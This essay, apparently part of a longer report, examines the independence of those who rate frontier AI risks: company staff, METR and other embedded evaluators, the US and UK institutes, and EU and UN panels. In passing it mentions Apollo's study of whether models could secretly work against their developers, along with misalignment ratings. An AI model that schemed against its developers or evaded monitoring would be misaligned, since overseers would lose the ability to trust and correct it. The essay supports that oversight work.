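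In September 2026 OpenAI gave its first Critical rating to GPT-6 Astra, for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to open its most advanced cyber abilities only to a group of testers at first. This restriction probably cost the company some sales, so its raters can evidently deliver an inconvenient result. But OpenAI still released Astra, so its executives never had to choose between the rating and the launch. Customers also learn from a Critical rating that a model is extremely capable.

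Anthropic grades the risks from its models in words such as "very low". One grade covers the risk that models will automate AI research and speed it up faster than safety work can follow. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, did so well on most of the relevant tests that those tests could no longer rule this ability out. According to its system card (the safety document that a developer publishes with a model), Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. None of them thought better tools could make the model a full replacement for a junior researcher within three months.

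A survey of 16 people can miss a minority view. If 17% of Anthropic's researchers had disagreed, a random sample of 16 would have included none of them about 5% of the time. The respondents also shared an employer and much of their information, and many Anthropic staff own shares in the company, problems that asking more colleagues would not have fixed.

METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its "very low" rating for automated research (METR, 2026). METR then issued a second review that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages missing from the public report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Members of the public could have spotted a weak argument in the report,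 but they could not have checked it against this material.

Anthropic's rating for misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, rose from "very low" in its July 2026 system card to "low" in September. A company that wanted only reassuring ratings would not have raised it. But readers can't tell from these words how large the increase was. If "very low" means 1 in 1,000 to one reader and 1 in 50 to another, they will disagree about whether "low" is alarming. No one can test the ratings' calibration either, because they are words rather than probabilities.

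Anthropic also decides how much outside scrutiny its risk reports must get. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, version 3.0 of the company's policy required an outside review only if a model met the very high bar of being "highly capable" and Anthropic judged its own redactions to the report significant. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors and has no financial stake in it, had to approve a report only when the case for going ahead relied partly on the model adding little to existing risk.

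In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Trust two further powers, to request an outside review and to approve the reviewers. This was an improvement, because someone other than the executives could now start a review. But Anthropic can remove these powers when it revises its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which had already reached version 3.4 by July.

### What outside evaluators may see and publish

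METR accepts no payment for its assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but developers give it free access to their models. A company that disliked METR's findings could refuse it access to the next model. METR doesn't need permission to test models that anyone can download, and it has tested several Chinese ones, including DeepSeek's, without any company involvement.

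Raters can get deep access when developers cooperate. In the pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the reasoning the models write out before they answer. The companies had to approve any non-public information in the report, but METR stated that, apart from cases it noted, they had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

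In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies. In October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started to give a METR team employee-level access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, lists the terms. The six researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic gave up the right to block their reports, but it may ask them to remove narrow categories of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may describe what it removed and publicly dispute the reasons.

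METR is the only evaluator on the top tier of access. Evaluators on the middle tier see less but can publish without approval. Evaluators on the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit, need Anthropic's permission to publish.

A company whose permission is needed to publish reviews can mislead readers without changing a word of them. Suppose evaluators complete ten reviews, six favourable and four unfavourable. If the company approves all six favourable reviews but only one unfavourable one, 86% of the published reviews are favourable, compared with 60% of all ten. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has done this. Outsiders could check if Anthropic published a list of every review it commissions.

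METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Removing such information serves public safety and the company's competitive position equally well, and an outsider cannot tell which mattered more to Anthropic.

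METR was at least allowed to publish a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. It also disclosed that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, which makes the redactions more serious because another expert might have read the same evidence differently. For this assessment Anthropic could redact anything non-public, a broader right than the October terms appear to give it, so later reports may look different.

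Evaluators can depend on a developer for money as well as access. Anthropic also appointed Accenture, a consulting firm that it pays directly. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group, and a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's criteria exclude evaluators who hold its shares. An unfavourable report could put Accenture's other business with Anthropic at risk, though, as with the FDA's advisers, a financial tie does not prove that Accenture will be lenient.

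OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In a commentary, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of what Altman had promised. Each team gets the access its assessment needs, instead of an employee's general access. METR, for instance, will examine OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) and will set its own priorities within that run.

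Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not to redact a finding just because it is unfavourable. Interviews are more tightly restricted. If an engineer told Apollo that someone had switched off a monitoring system, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions.

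Goodfire's position is different because OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for its findings. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Declining shows some independence, but it is awkward for any auditor to have a client that might want to buy it.

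### The American institute

Government evaluators do not depend on a developer for their pay, but they can lose their posts for political reasons. President Biden's 2023 executive order led to the creation of the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* reported that its main work stayed much the same, although Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as a break with "censorship and regulations".

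Three people held or were about to hold the top job at CAISI between April and July 2026. The first, Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, was out after four days, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, quotes a Commerce Department official who thanked Burns but said the department had chosen another course. According to the Washington Post, as relayed in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, the White House removed him after realising he had worked for Anthropic.

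A recent job at Anthropic is a conflict of interest for someone whose institute tests Anthropic's models. But the department could have kept Burns out of those tests and let him run the rest. The administration also had quarrels with the company. The Financial Express article *Who is Arvind Raman?* reports that in June, after a dispute involving the Pentagon, the Commerce Department temporarily imposed export restrictions that affected Anthropic.

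His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The department confirmed the resignation to Axios but gave no reason (*Scoop*, 2026). An official later said the appointment had been interim from the start (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). No published evidence connects his departure to a rating. Arvind Raman, who runs the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), became acting head.

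Reports of direct interference concern publication. On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out an executive order of 2 June (Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story). The order created a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. In a letter on 26 June, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research as far as possible.

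Classifying some findings is sensible, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into computers would help criminals, but a government could still publish the grade and withhold the method. The pause cannot have stopped every publication, since NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that a Chinese company released on 16 June. One assessment is too little evidence that officials allow reports on the weaknesses of Chinese models but not of American ones. If they did, the public would get a misleading comparison even if every published rating were accurate.

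The institute has changed its name again, as the title of that page shows, after President Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Its remit covers cyber, biological and chemical risks, but it must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and help ensure that the United States dominates international standards. Staff who must promote an industry's interests have a reason to rate its products leniently, much as a British department has a stake in the score for the hazard it is responsible for.

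The institute has about $15 million this year, including half of a two-year loan, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Some members of Congress want to increase its budget and establish it in law. A statute would make it harder for an administration to close or redirect the institute, but what happened to the vaccine panel suggests that the statute would also need to cover appointments and removals.

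### British, European and UN bodies

Britain's AI Safety Institute opened in 2023 within the science department. In February 2025, the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Like its American counterpart, it tests unreleased models only because developers agree to it.

The European Union's scientific panel has the strongest legal position. Under the AI Act of 2024, its experts must be independent of AI developers, and they can send the European Commission a *qualified alert* about a general-purpose model they suspect poses a serious risk across the EU. The Commission can then demand documents, evaluate the model and order the developer to reduce the risk. But the experts can't impose anything themselves, and the Commission selects them.

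The other two international bodies assess research instead of individual products. In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI, whose members serve in a personal capacity and report every year. The *International AI Safety Report* came out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. The British government chose the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it, and about 30 countries nominated advisers. Its writers had full discretion over the content. Neither body can block a model's release, so developers have little reason to pressure the members, although governments may object to what the members write.

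| Raters | Who appoints them | Who pays | Removal or term | Who controls the evidence | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's own staff | The company | The company | The company can remove them | The company | The company |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic invites METR | METR's donors | Anthropic can end access | Anthropic | METR, after redactions |
| US institute | Commerce Department | Federal government | Commerce Department can replace the head | Developers, by agreement | The institute, if officials permit |
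| British institute | Science department | British government | Science department can replace the head | Developers, by agreement | The institute |
| EU scientific panel | European Commission | European Commission | Renewable two-year terms | Developers, but the Commission can compel them | Alerts go to the Commission |
| UN scientific panel | General Assembly, from the secretary-general's list | UN, for the secretariat | Three-year terms | Mostly published research | The panel |
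| *International AI Safety Report* | Britain chose the chair | British government, for the secretariat | Governments can stop commissioning it | Mostly published research | The chair and writers |

Protection from dismissal does not help raters much if a developer can withhold the evidence. The UN panel's members have fixed terms, but they cannot make a company hand over a model. METR's researchers have far more access, but could lose it at any time.

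### Promised and compulsory audits

On 29 September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026), they agreed to keep internal monitoring teams, commission independent outside assessments and set up independent board committees to receive the audit reports and make sure the company fixes any faults. The accord is voluntary and only "morally binding", so no one can use it to force a company to act on a bad audit.

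A new government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has 120 days to recommend federal rules, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force, which will also review how companies report hacks and security breaches.

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model, but it does not require them to hire outside evaluators. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will similarly require developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

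California's law protects employees whose job is to assess safety risks. A developer may not punish them for warning the authorities of a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The rule gives much less protection to an employee who only rates a model as riskier than her manager would like.

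### Company pressure and ministerial pressure

Companies can influence their raters in the same ways that ministers can. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners. That month the company moved Aleksander Madry, the head of the team responsible for the tests, to other research. No outside body had to approve the move, which may have been unrelated to his team's ratings.

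Companies' motives are easier to predict than those of governments, which may want a risk rated higher or lower. British ministers wanted cannabis in a higher class than their advisers did, while Italian officials wanted less alarm about earthquakes. An AI developer usually gains from a low risk rating, because it can sell sooner and spend less on safeguards. Competition adds to the pressure, since a rival may launch while the raters are still working. The main exception is a capability rating, because a high score is also good publicity.

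A bigger difference is who controls the evidence. After his dismissal, David Nutt could gather a new committee and score the drugs again, because ministers did not own the drugs or the death statistics. An evaluator who loses access to an unreleased AI model can no longer test it. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses an unreleased Anthropic model that scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Only people given access by Anthropic can check that result or run a better test.

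The public record contains few cases in which someone demonstrably interfered with a rating of an AI system.

- Anthropic's redactions are the best documented, because METR disclosed them. They removed evidence, but METR could still publish its main conclusions.
- The Commerce Department acknowledges that it replaced Burns. The claim that his time at Anthropic was the reason comes from a newspaper report.
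- The order to pause CAISI's publications also comes from press reports, with unnamed sources.

The other cases show an opportunity to interfere, but not actual interference. OpenAI's executives can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice, but that does not mean they have done so to protect a launch. Accenture's other business with Anthropic gives it a reason to be lenient, but does not show that it has been. In June 2026, Trump removed job protections from about 8,000 federal workers, according to AIP's *The Week of June 8, 2026* (2026). This matters for AI ratings only if those workers include people who produce them. Interference inside a company would leave fewer traces than interference by a minister, because companies do not have to publish their internal letters or answer questions in a legislature.

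Developers have a strong case for rating their own systems. They know how they trained a model, can test it months before anyone else, and employ many of the people best able to test it. A government that relied only on outside evaluators would get later and less informed ratings. OpenAI has let outside teams test early versions of its models since GPT-4, but treats their work as a supplement to its own. Some secrecy is also reasonable, since publishing a method that speeds up AI research could bring about sooner the dangers that evaluators are trying to measure.

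Critics accept much of this but object to the developer's control over the result. The people who know a system best can supply the evidence without also deciding whether it is safe enough. Giving that decision to a public body would not necessarily solve the problem. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that staff cuts, contradictory aims and openness to outside interests have undermined trust in the US government's ability to oversee AI.

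The critics are right about the final decision, and developers would not have to publish their secrets to separate it from the evidence. A developer could give the unredacted assessment to a second reviewer that it did not choose, does not pay, and cannot prevent from seeing the next model. That reviewer would publish a judgment on whether the hidden evidence supports the rating and whether each redaction was necessary.
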